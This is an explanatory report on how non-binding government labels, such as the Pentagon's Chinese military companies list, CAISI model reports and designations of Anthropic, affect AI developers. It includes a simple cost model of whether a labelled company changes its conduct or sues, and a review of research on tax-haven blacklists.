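# Official public labels without penalties and their effect on AI developers

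## What a non-binding label is

Governments sometimes publicly label an AI company, or one of its models, without fining the company or banning it from doing anything. In January 2025 the US Department of Defense added Tencent, the Chinese games and social media company, to its list of "Chinese military companies". Tencent said the listing was a mistake and would not affect its business, according to The Standard's *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms*, but its Hong Kong shares fell more than 7%, according to Bloomberg's *US Adds Tencent and Tesla’s China Battery Maker to Blacklist* (2025).

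By late 2026, authorities in the United States, Japan, China and the European Union had either used public statements of this kind on AI companies or given themselves the means to. These statements appeal to officials partly because they are quick to issue. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) uses the term "soft law" for voluntary frameworks, which officials can write quickly and revise easily, and which rely only on reputation and public scrutiny. A public label applies that pressure to one named company. The company may fix whatever earned it the label, but it may also ignore the label, sue, or share less with the government that issued it.

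### Terms, and cases that strain them

A *developer* is a company or group that trains AI models and releases them. A *label* is a public statement that puts a named developer or model in a category, such as "security risk" or "signatory". A minister's speech about the dangers of foreign AI names nobody, so it is not a label. A request to a developer is not a label either, even if the developer complies. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI held back the full launch, as Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. The request changed OpenAI's plans but did not put the company in a category.

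A *designation* is a label that a public authority issues under a stated procedure or law. The Pentagon's list is an example. Section 1260H of the defence act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish it every year until the end of 2030, and the Department of Defense (2026) cites this duty in its June notice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, has published reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that rate named models on security, among other things. These reports are labels, but they do not put DeepSeek in a legal category. DeepSeek's main models are also *open-weight*, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. A warning may put off new users, but it doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

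A *non-binding* label imposes no fine, ban or legal duty on the labelled party by itself, but other laws can attach consequences to it. Soon after Tencent's listing, Morgan Lewis' *DOD's Expanding List of Chinese Military Companies* (2025) advised clients that a listing alone did not stop American businesses from dealing with a company, though it could be a sign of further government action. Congress had already passed a ban on Pentagon contracts with listed companies, to start on June 30, 2026, so the 7% fall in Tencent's share price may reflect the coming ban as much as any loss of standing.

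A *sanction* is a penalty or restriction that the law imposes, such as a fine, a contracting ban or an export control. The list stopped being non-binding in the strict sense when the ban took effect on June 30, because listed companies now lose Pentagon contracts automatically. In October 2026, Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* still described the designation as imposing no formal sanctions, which is correct if the word covers only measures such as asset freezes and trade bans. The ban changed little for companies that sell nothing to the American military.

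*Escalation* is the step from a label to a sanction on the same party, and *delisting* is removal from a list or withdrawal of a label. "Delist" can also mean removing a company's shares from a stock exchange. When the Pentagon enlarged its list in June 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, in *American Companies & Governments Should Cut Ties* (2026), demanded that American stock exchanges "delist" the companies on it in this second sense, which would be escalation.

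*Reputational cost* is what a labelled party loses because customers, investors, staff or officials think worse of it. It is easily confused with other losses, as a complaint by Alibaba shows. The Pentagon added Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company that also develops the Qwen AI models, to its list in June 2026, and Alibaba sued within weeks. AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026) reports that the company argued it was losing backers in the United States, which is a reputational cost. Alibaba also argued that it could no longer keep lobbyists who had represented it for years, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*. That loss came from a separate law, which bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that use a listed company's lobbyists, and not from the lobbyists' opinion of Alibaba. A federal judge blocked that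 restriction in October 2026, but the ruling could not relieve the loss of backers.

*Naming and shaming* is narrower than labelling. It means publicising a party's bad conduct so that others press it to change. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) applies the phrase to the early years of the Pentagon's list, when a listing led American companies to think about cutting ties that were still legal. The phrase fits the list only loosely because, although outsiders did apply pressure, the Pentagon mostly publicised companies' connections rather than their conduct.

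### From a test report to an export control

Labels and sanctions can be ranked by their direct legal effect. From weakest to strongest, they are a published test result, a list or public notice with no legal effect, a list that other rules later refer to, a contracting ban, and an export control, which restricts who may receive a product. The table ranks the main AI cases this way, with one confidential designation at the end for comparison.

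| Step | Who labels | What is labelled | Direct legal effect | Way off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | CAISI | DeepSeek's models | None | No procedure; a later model can earn a better result |
| Public notice | Japan's government, under its 2025 AI law | A company behind a serious abuse of AI | None; the law has no fines | No list to leave; the company can correct its conduct |
| Public notice | Chinese regulators | Apps, AI chatbots among them, that break data rules | None from the notice, though the breach is already illegal | Correct the fault |
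| List with no penalty | European Commission | Developers that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI | None for absence; signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | A developer signs or withdraws |
| List that other rules refer to | US Department of Defense | Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime and others | No Pentagon contracts since June 30, 2026; limits on indirect purchases from June 2027 | Ask for reconsideration, sue, or have no US operations |
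| Contracting ban | US Department of Defense | Anthropic, as a "supply chain risk" | The Pentagon can order contractors to stop using its products | Court challenge, with one win and one loss by November 2026 |
| Export control | US Commerce Department | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Commitments to the government; lifted June 30, 2026 |
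| Not public | Director of the US National Security Agency | A "covered frontier model" | None; voluntary early access for the government | No stated procedure |

The upper steps differ from the lower ones in whom they bind. A CAISI report binds nobody. The ban on Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, binds contractors only when a Pentagon contracting officer directs them in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The export control of June 2026 bound Anthropic and covered all use by foreign nationals, including those employed by the company. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for its customers, according to Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

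Harsher measures do not necessarily last longer. The export control, the harshest measure in the table, lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for releasing them, and report malicious activity. Tencent faced a much milder measure but was still trying to get off the Pentagon's list a year and a half after being added to it.

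A label can also become more binding while its wording stays the same. The Pentagon's list did because Congress kept adding rules that refer to it. Beyond the contracting ban, the rules cover purchases of certain AI applications and federal money for biotechnology equipment. Congress has also asked the President to report on whether listed companies belong on a Treasury list that would bar Americans from trading their shares. DLA Piper (2026) still describes Section 1260H as principally a disclosure mandate that may be a precursor to action by other agencies.

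Liu describes cybersecurity guidance that followed the same route. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. In 2016 officials reorganized the yearly audits of federal agencies around its categories, and in 2017 an executive order made agencies use it, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors followed, and several states began to give companies that adopted it a defence in data-breach lawsuits. It remains voluntary for private industry in general. By contrast, a 2015 draft law to enforce the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012, found no sponsor in Congress. Liu attributes the difference to the leverage the government had over the agencies it funded and the contractors it bought from, but not over Facebook or Google. The explanation fits the Pentagon's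 list, whose first hard consequences also came through procurement, though two contrasting cases cannot establish a rule.

### What the label is about, and who hears it

A label can be *conduct-based*, meaning it depends on what a developer does, or *status-based*, meaning it depends on attributes such as the developer's nationality or ownership. The criteria for the Pentagon's list are mostly status-based. They cover companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with Chinese military and certain other government bodies, as well as "military-civil fusion contributors". According to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, these contributors can include companies that receive "assistance, operational direction or policy guidance" from the Chinese government or Communist Party. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of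 China’s biggest companies*, notes that the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States. Alibaba objects that the ministry the Pentagon ties it to is only its regulator, as it would be for any company operating in China.

How a developer can respond to a label depends on whether the label concerns its model's performance or the company's affiliations. DeepSeek can address a poor security result by training a model that resists attack better. A company that the Pentagon has listed for its affiliations can dispute the facts, restructure its ownership or leave the American market. The Pentagon removed ten entities from its list in June 2026, all because it found that they did not operate in the United States.

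Some labels are hard to classify. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation of Anthropic based on how the company trains Claude, and attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term, both of which are conduct. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a California court struck down a parallel designation in August 2026 as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. Public statements are also conduct, but a government may not lawfully punish a company for them.

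Labels can also be negative, like "security risk", or positive, like "signatory" or "certified". A positive label puts pressure on the companies that lack it. The European Commission publishes the developers that signed its code, so readers can work out who is missing. Absence is weak evidence against a developer, which may have refused to sign, not got round to it, or offer nothing in Europe. Certification is a stronger claim than signing. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports little expectation that anyone can truly certify an AI model as safe, because people use the technology in every industry and safety tests rely on knowledge of past mistakes. A government contract can act as an informal positive label. Liu argues that federal adoption improves a developer's reputation with state, local and private buyers, so losing it would hurt the developer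 beyond the loss of the contract itself.

Finally, a government can announce its judgement or tell only the developer. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". The order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) provides for sharing the assessments with developers "as appropriate" and rules out mandatory licensing. Strictly, this is not a label, because the public never hears of it. Customers and investors cannot react, so the developer's reputation does not suffer and it has only the government's reaction to consider. The developer also has little basis for disputing the judgement, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini points to the classified record and the lack of a defined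 standard. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a middle course borrowed from export controls on encryption, where the government published the threshold, a key length in bits, and kept its assessment methods secret.

### Cost, change and the intended change

Discussions of labels often mix up three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the label costs the company anything. Share prices are the usual evidence, but they are hard to interpret. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a list that included Alibaba and Baidu and withdrew it minutes later, so it had no legal effect. The companies' shares still swung, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). In June, when the Pentagon did list the companies, Alibaba's American shares fell 1% and Baidu's fell 2.1% that day. Investors had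 had four months' warning by then, so the small drops are weak evidence of the full cost.

Companies' own accounts of a label's effects also vary with the audience. Tencent had good reason to call the listing harmless when speaking to its shareholders. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company that joined the list in 2026, told a court that the label had caused irreparable harm, which a company must usually show to get a government decision suspended quickly.

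A label can hurt a company without changing its behavior, if changing would hurt it more. A company can also change beforehand to avoid a label, and a study that looks only at labelled companies will miss this. Comparing labelled companies with unlabelled ones runs into the *selection problem*: the two groups already differed before the label, so a simple comparison is misleading. The Pentagon lists prominent Chinese companies with American business, and those companies would have been reacting to the US-China trade conflict even without a list. Likewise, if CAISI picks models to test because they are popular, a later change in their popularity may have nothing to do with its report.

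A company may respond to a label without changing in the way the labeller wanted. Alibaba hired lawyers after its listing. A company could also close its American offices to escape the Pentagon's list and keep the same ties to the Chinese military. Judging whether a label worked therefore requires knowing what officials wanted from it, and they may want several things. The chairman of the House committee described the June list as a warning to American businesses and to every level of government. If its purpose was to warn buyers, the list could succeed without any Chinese company changing, and the evidence of its effect would be in what American buyers did.

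## How a label without a penalty can cost a company something

How much a company loses from a non-binding label depends on the reactions of customers, business partners, staff, investors, lenders, and officials with the power to escalate. Most figures on these reactions come from companies in the middle of a lawsuit, so they call for the same caution as WuXi AppTec's claim of irreparable harm. The most detailed come from Anthropic, whose designation carried a contracting ban and came with a presidential order telling federal agencies to stop using its models. They help show who reacts and why, but probably overstate the losses a label alone would cause.

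### Customers, partners and staff

Customers may leave a company because they believe the label, or because they worry that their own customers will believe it. DroneDJ reports that DJI, a Chinese drone maker that the Pentagon listed in 2022, claimed in a lawsuit that American and foreign customers had ended contracts or refused new ones because of the military label. The list did not require the foreign customers to do anything.

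In March 2026, Anthropic's lawyer told a judge that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about continuing. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake*, a pharmaceutical company asked to shorten its contract by ten months, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute. Neither is an obvious defence supplier. Customers were probably cautious partly because they could not tell how far the government's action reached, so a vague label can cost a company more than a clear one with the same legal effect. Anthropic's executives allowed for the chance that a customer would take a "maximal reading" of the action when they estimated that the company could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales,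 harm reputation*.

Business partners have their own sales to protect. One partner of Anthropic's switched from Claude to a rival model for a project at the US Food and Drug Administration, which Anthropic said cost it more than $100 million in expected revenue. The partner was serving a federal agency, though, so the president's order probably caused most of that loss. Partners can also take the company's side. Microsoft, which owns a stake in Anthropic, urged the judge to block the government's action temporarily, citing what it would cost government suppliers to remove Anthropic's software.

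The evidence that labels affect staff is weaker. DJI claimed that its employees had faced harassment and stigma. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale named current and future employees among the people whose opinion of the company could suffer from government action. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence that anyone left. The serious loss for an AI developer would be researchers who quit or turn down a job, but dozens of researchers at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google wrote to the judge in its support.

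### Investors and lenders

Shareholders sell if they expect lower revenue or a later sanction, and lenders may charge more for the same reasons. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from British finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines announcements by two British authorities between 2001 and 2011. At the time, these authorities made a case public only after they had finished it and set the penalty, so investors learned about both at once. The researchers subtracted the payments each company had to make from the fall in its market value. The remaining loss, which they attribute to reputation, was nearly nine times the size of the fines.

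They also found that the reputational loss had no relation to the size of the fine, so the publicity seems to have had an effect of its own. This gives some hope that a label could work without a fine, although every company in the study also had to pay something. The loss appeared only when the misconduct had hurt the company's own customers or investors. When it had hurt outsiders, for instance through money laundering, share prices did not move. The three researchers concluded in a VoxEU article that regulators should set much larger penalties for wrongs against outsiders.

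For AI, this suggests that a label's effect depends heavily on its subject. A report that a model is easy to hijack alerts businesses to a risk they would take on by using it. A finding that a model helps people make weapons mostly matters to people who never dealt with the developer, and customers can keep buying at no risk to themselves. Labels without penalties may therefore be weakest where the danger to the public is greatest.

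Investors do not treat all AI risks alike. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure four kinds of AI risk, including privacy and misuse. U.S. share returns reflected companies' exposure to at least one kind, but the effect differed by kind.

Another way to see whether bad publicity costs AI companies money is to look at what they tell investors afterwards. American law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents of harm caused by AI systems and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used such systems. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages on AI risk into the same 24 types of risk, and their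 sorting agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of each. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later filings.

In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. In another 845, it had already disclosed the risk and went on doing so. Here an incident could have prompted a more candid warning, and it rarely did:

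| What the company did with its existing warning | Share of the 845 incidents |
|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 45% |
| Edited it without adding anything about the risk | 44% |
| Added information about that type of risk | 8% |
| Referred to the technology, product or harm involved | 2.7% |
| Reported the incident itself | 1.2% |

Tesla is among the few that became specific. After a fatal crash, its filing of July 2022 named its Full Self-Driving feature.

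The incidents may have cost these companies too little to mention. Or a broad warning from earlier years may already have protected them legally, leaving no reason to revise it. Allmendinger and colleagues observed filings, not costs, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not filing with the commission. The incidents in the database also differ from official labels because most became known through the press, and investors might take an official finding more seriously.

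Still, the split by type of harm resembles the British one. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false output, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it stayed near 100%. The researchers suggest that public authorities could make such harms matter to investors, for instance through fines. They point out that AI safety institutes can test models but cannot fine anyone.

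### Officials who may escalate

Investors and customers also watch for what officials will do next. Companies on the Pentagon's list have often later faced export controls, procurement bans or other restrictions, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*.

Because of the selection problem, this doesn't show that the listing caused the later restrictions. Officials might have restricted some of these companies anyway. Only the added risk of a sanction counts as harm from the label. That risk should be larger where officials have an easy next step, such as the purchasing rules that, according to Liu, made voluntary cybersecurity guidance more binding.

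### When changing pays

A small model can show when these losses would lead a company to change. Let L be what the company loses by staying labelled, through all the people above except officials. Let p be the extra chance of a sanction that the label brings, and S the loss from that sanction. The expected cost of staying labelled is then

H = L + pS.

Suppose the company can change the conduct behind the label at a cost of c, and that officials would then delist it with probability q. If it does nothing, it expects to lose H. If it changes, it pays c and still expects to lose H with probability 1 − q, so its total expected loss is c + (1 − q)H. Changing is cheaper when

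c < qH.

This example uses invented figures, with dollar amounts in millions. If L = 40, p = 0.1 and S = 300, escalation adds 30 to the expected loss and H is 70. If officials reliably delist companies that improve (q = 0.8), the company will spend up to 56 on changing. If they seldom do (q = 0.1), it will spend no more than 7, and doubling L to 80 raises that limit only to 11. In this example, a government that wants better conduct gains far more from making delisting credible than from making the label more damaging.

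A company also needs to know what to fix. According to DroneDJ, DJI said the Pentagon gave no clear reason for listing it until DJI threatened legal action in September 2023. Such a company cannot tell which change would get it delisted, so q is close to zero even if it was listed because of its conduct.

For a purely status-based label, q is zero because nothing the company does differently affects the reason for the label. The limit on c is then also zero, however much the label hurts the company. If S were 3,000 instead of 300, H would rise to 340 and the company would still spend nothing on changing. This result assumes that good conduct brings no benefit unless it leads to delisting. If good conduct also made officials less likely to escalate, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.05, it would be worth 15 with S at 300, even to a company that could never leave the list.

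L can be negative if a label attracts supporters. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract and label the company a national security risk unless it allowed "all lawful purposes" for its models. Anthropic refused, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the top app in the United States within days. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Some of that growth probably had nothing to do with the dispute, and Axios described the long-term effect on the business as unclear. Free users may also bring in much less money than the hesitating business customers. But for a company that sells mainly to the public, the gain could be larger than the loss. If L were −50 in the example,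 H would be −20, and the company would be better off labelled.

### When suing beats changing

A company can also go to court. Suppose a lawsuit costs k and removes the label with probability w. Its expected gain is wH − k, while the expected gain from changing is qH − c. Suing is better than changing when

wH − k > qH − c,

and better than doing nothing when k < wH. Suppose that the lawsuit costs 10 and has a 30% chance of success, and that changing costs 30. The table gives the expected gain from each choice, compared with doing nothing.

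| Case | H | Most worth spending on change | Gain from changing | Gain from suing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting likely (q = 0.8) | 70 | 56 | 26 | 11 | Change |
| Delisting unlikely (q = 0.1) | 70 | 7 | −23 | 11 | Sue |
| Status-based label (q = 0) | 70 | 0 | −30 | 11 | Sue |
| Label attracts supporters (L = −50, q = 0.8) | −20 | Nothing | −46 | −16 | Do nothing |

With these figures, suing is a better choice than changing whenever q is below about 0.59. So companies tend to sue over a label when they have no good way to get it removed, even if each lawsuit will probably fail. According to the South China Morning Post, DJI dealt with the Pentagon for more than 16 months before it sued, as one would expect of a company that gradually gave up on persuading officials.

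Real values of w are hard to guess. The law firm White & Case notes that courts give the Pentagon broad deference on national security, as the judge did in upholding DJI's listing. One judge dissented when an appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A lawsuit may also reduce L before any ruling, if customers take it as a sign that the company has nothing to hide. The model leaves out this effect and the losses that build up while a case is pending.

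### What observers can learn from a label

L depends partly on how much a label changes people's opinion of the company. In economics, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers a similar problem, in which employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and education makes nobody more productive.

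Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would have 0.5 left after paying for it, so these workers skip it and earn 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so these workers get the education. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct, and any threshold between 1 and 2 units would give the same result. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

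The same condition applies to labels that companies choose, so a "signatory" label is evidence of a developer's care only if signing is less burdensome for careful developers than for careless ones. Spence also distinguished signals, which a person can change, from indices, such as sex or race, which a person cannot. Conduct-based labels are similar to signals and status-based labels to indices, though a company can sometimes change its ownership at great expense.

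When the government imposes the label, its effect on an observer's opinion depends on how often officials label safe and unsafe developers. If, for example, 20 of 100 developers are unsafe, and officials label 90% of the unsafe ones and 30% of the safe ones, they label 18 unsafe developers and 24 safe ones. By Bayes' rule, an observer who knows only that a developer was labelled should put the chance that it is unsafe at 18 in 42, or 43%, up from 20%. Unlabelled developers benefit, because only 2 of the remaining 58 are unsafe, or about 3%. If officials instead label 30% of both groups, they label 6 unsafe developers and 24 safe ones, so the chance that a labelled developer is unsafe is 6 in 30, still 20%.

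The Pentagon's list looks closer to the second case, at least as evidence about AI safety. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reports that the Pentagon cited the same ground for adding all three companies, including the carmaker BYD: affiliation with China's industry ministry. A careful Chinese AI developer is about as likely as a careless one to have dealings with that ministry. The list has also grown from roughly 130 entities to 188 in a year, according to *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (Tang, 2026). A label distinguishes companies less as officials apply it more widely.

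A label may give customers good reason to leave even if they don't believe the accusation. They may learn from it that sanctions are more likely, and may not want to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

A label on one company can also lead people to think worse of similar companies that were not labelled. After American regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests in 2015, the damage spread to other German carmakers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites an estimate that the harm to their reputation was equivalent to losing 34.6% of a year's American sales, or 23.5% after counting the customers they gained from Volkswagen. A label on one Chinese AI developer could harm others in the same way, however well they behaved. Mistaken beliefs of this kind can last. In Spence's model, employers who drive a group of workers out of their market never get the experience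 that would correct their beliefs about that group. American buyers who avoided every Chinese developer would also lack the experience to correct theirs.

### Why a threat may work better than a label

A developer has more to gain from becoming safe before it is labelled than after. Suppose, as before, that officials label 90% of unsafe developers and 30% of safe ones, and that a label costs H = 70. An unsafe developer that becomes safe lowers its chance of a label by 60 percentage points, which is worth 42. Once it has the label, the same change is worth only 7 if delisting is unlikely. A developer that could become safe at a cost of 30 would do so under threat of a label but not after receiving one. Some research on countries that governments threatened to list is consistent with this.

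The difference arises because labels are hard to undo. Officials who withdraw one may have to admit a mistake, and customers who have left may not return. A developer can also give way in private before a label is published. But a threat won't work if safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to be labelled, because changing then doesn't reduce a developer's risk of getting a label.

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 shows that a threat can fail for reasons the model does not capture well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that "threats do not change our position", even though the threat included losing the contract. A company that refuses on principle, or out of pride, may not be weighing costs as the model assumes, although its refusal could be described as a very high c. Giving in may also look worse in public than being labelled.

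The model also treats q as if it depended on the company, but politics can decide who is on a list. In February 2026, while officials were preparing President Trump's visit to Beijing, the Pentagon briefly posted a version that left out two Chinese memory chipmakers, ChangXin and Yangtze. The June version, published after the visit, included both. A company that sees the list change with diplomacy has little reason to think that better conduct will get it removed.

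A company's home government may also step in. After the June listing, China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. If that meant giving a listed company in the example public contracts worth 30, H would fall from 70 to 40. At q = 0.8, the most the company would spend on changing would then fall from 56 to 32. Beijing could also raise c by punishing companies that gave in to American demands.

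## What public lists did to the conduct of governments

Since 2000, governments and international bodies have published lists of countries that shelter tax evaders, tolerate money laundering or fail to stop human trafficking. Most listed countries face little or no direct penalty, and researchers have studied the effects of these lists far more closely than those of labels on AI developers. Their work helps test the cost model's predictions that the threat of a label changes behavior more than the label itself does, and that a label works better if there is a known way to get it removed.

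The selection problem affects all of this research. Officials list countries with weak laws, which have the most room to improve and are often under other pressure as well. The United States, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were pushing tax havens to reform at the same time as the European Union, so a listed country that passed a better law might have passed it anyway. Selection can also exaggerate the financial harm a list does, because a country in crisis may lose foreign money and be listed for the same underlying reasons. Some researchers compare each country with its own past, and others adjust for differences in economic conditions. The most convincing work compares countries that narrowly qualified for scrutiny with countries that narrowly escaped it.

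### The first lists of tax havens

In 2000 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, published a list of tax havens. By 2017 only Trinidad and Tobago was left on it, and the OECD stopped publishing it, according to Laffitte and Montagner's *Effective Tax Blacklists* (2025). Removal from a list is poor evidence of reform unless the standard stays fixed, because countries can also come off when less is asked of them. LSE Business Review's *The OECD and the lost battle to impose sanctions on tax havens* (2016) reports that the OECD defined a tax haven by four features in 1998, then pursued only one of them, and gradually took countries off the list while many of the problems remained.

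The political scientist Jason Sharman argued in 2009 that naming a country could hurt it even without sanctions. Once an authority calls a place a tax haven, investors become wary of it, and its government reforms to keep them. Laffitte and Montagner cite the Cayman Islands and Mauritius as governments that acted before they had lost anything. They explain that countries are more likely to act early if they depend on institutional investors, who may be especially sensitive to reputation. Countries that depend on individual investors tend to wait until money leaves. Saint Kitts and Nevis took corrective action in 2000, after it was blacklisted by both the OECD and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards.

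Kudrle (2009), in *Did blacklisting hurt the tax havens?*, tested the financial part of this argument. He predicted eight measures of banking activity from their own past values and looked for a break when a haven joined or left one of three lists, two from the OECD and one from FATF. Banking business fell after some listings and rose after others, and Kudrle suggested that investors probably act on information other than the lists. His method compares each haven only with itself, so a financial shock in the same months as a listing change could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one.

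Sharman and Kudrle could both be right. If a government gives in before its investors leave, no money moves, and the threat's effect does not show up in banking figures. This also makes Sharman's account hard to refute with financial data, and his own evidence on this point is thin. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, object that he studied a small sample of countries and largely assumed that investors would react.

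In a study of when blacklisting works, Eggenberger (2018) argued that a FATF listing brings more sanctions and more damage to a country's reputation than an OECD listing, which may explain why FATF had more success. IFC Review's *The Big Debate* claims that even a list people consider illegitimate will work if it accuses countries of something shameful and threatens painful sanctions. Both explanations include sanctions, so they give little reason to expect much from a list without them.

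### What the EU's list changed, and when

The EU's first attempt, in 2015, named every country or territory that appeared on the national blacklists of at least ten member states. The listed places complained that the result was arbitrary because member states used different criteria. The EU replied that it had never meant the publication to be a list, removed several names within months and quietly dropped it.

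The EU's second attempt at a blacklist followed a formal procedure, which gave Collin (2020, *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?*) a way around the selection problem. In 2016 the EU ranked 160 countries and territories by their economic ties with the EU, their financial activity and the quality of their government. It converted the ranks to percentages, with low numbers for the highest ranks. Countries below 60, 40 and 70 on the three measures qualified for review, so a country with scores of 59, 39 and 69 qualified and one with 61, 41 and 71 did not, although their scores were nearly the same. Collin compared countries near these cutoffs, a method called regression discontinuity. If nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoffs, a sudden difference in conduct there must come from the review and what followed it.

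The EU selected 81 countries and territories and, in the first half of 2017, screened them against its tax standards. It then wrote to those that fell short, asking them to commit to improvements by the end of 2018. In December 2017 it published a blacklist of 17 that had made no credible commitment and a "grey list" of 47 that had. Countries just inside the cutoff for selection were 60 to 75 percentage points more likely than those just outside to end up on one of the two lists. The table gives Collin's main estimates of what else the review changed.

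| Outcome | Effect of selection for review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the Inclusive Framework, a forum whose members commit to minimum standards against profit shifting | 70 to 100 percentage points more likely | Some versions of the estimate exceed 100 points, an artefact of the method |
| Having had tax rules inspected by the EU or OECD, with no harmful scheme left | 68 to 100 points more likely | A country that nobody inspected counts as a failure |
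| A good rating for handing over tax information on request | Up to 90 points more likely, or no clear effect | The answer depends on how Collin measured distance from the cutoff |
| Average score on tax transparency | No clear effect | Too few countries to detect an effect much below 50 points |
| Average score on measures against profit shifting | No clear effect | The same |

The clearest change was in which countries joined the forum. By the summer of 2017, reviewed countries near the cutoff were already much more likely to be members. The EU did not publish its lists until December, so its attention and the threat of being listed must have caused this. Collin also compared all the reviewed countries with all the others over time, which is a weaker test because the two groups differed to begin with. Reviewed countries that escaped both lists became 17 points more likely to join, compared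 with 34 points for grey-listed countries and 44 for blacklisted ones. The differences between these figures do not measure the effect of a harsher label, because the countries had partly sorted themselves into the three groups by how they answered the EU's letters.

This fits the prediction that a threat does more than a label. But the EU also told each government what was wrong, talked to it and followed its progress, so some governments may have joined because they now understood what the EU wanted. Collin's method cannot separate the effect of this help from the effect of the fear of being named.

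Joining a forum is also a modest change, since it commits a government to future reforms without carrying them out. Collin estimates that about 17 of the forum's 137 members in 2020 joined because of the EU. *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting* (Collin 2023), a World Bank paper that looked again four years after the EU began listing, found only limited improvements in tax governance and no clear effect on offshore wealth or corporate profit shifting. Collin's main explanation is that most of this money was in places the EU had not targeted. Laffitte and Montagner likewise found that only about 1% of the world's foreign corporate profits were in countries on the EU's blacklist.

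A changing list can also create the appearance of success. France has kept its own blacklist since 2010, and the share of French firms with ownership links to countries on it has fallen. When Laffitte and Montagner held the list constant, the fall disappeared, because firms had kept their links while France had taken some of the countries off the list.

In its first years, the EU's blacklist was close to a label without a penalty. Listed countries could no longer channel certain EU funds, but member states had only promised further measures, and it was unclear how quickly they would act. From 2021 the EU required each member state to apply at least one tax measure against blacklisted countries, according to IFC Review's *Three years after the EU blacklist arrived what has changed*. A case from Ecuador suggests that a direct penalty can add a lot to a list's effect. In 2015 the country imposed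 an extra tax on firms whose ultimate owners were in blacklisted countries. Laffitte and Montagner report that these firms switched almost completely to owners elsewhere, and that their declared profits and tax bills rose.

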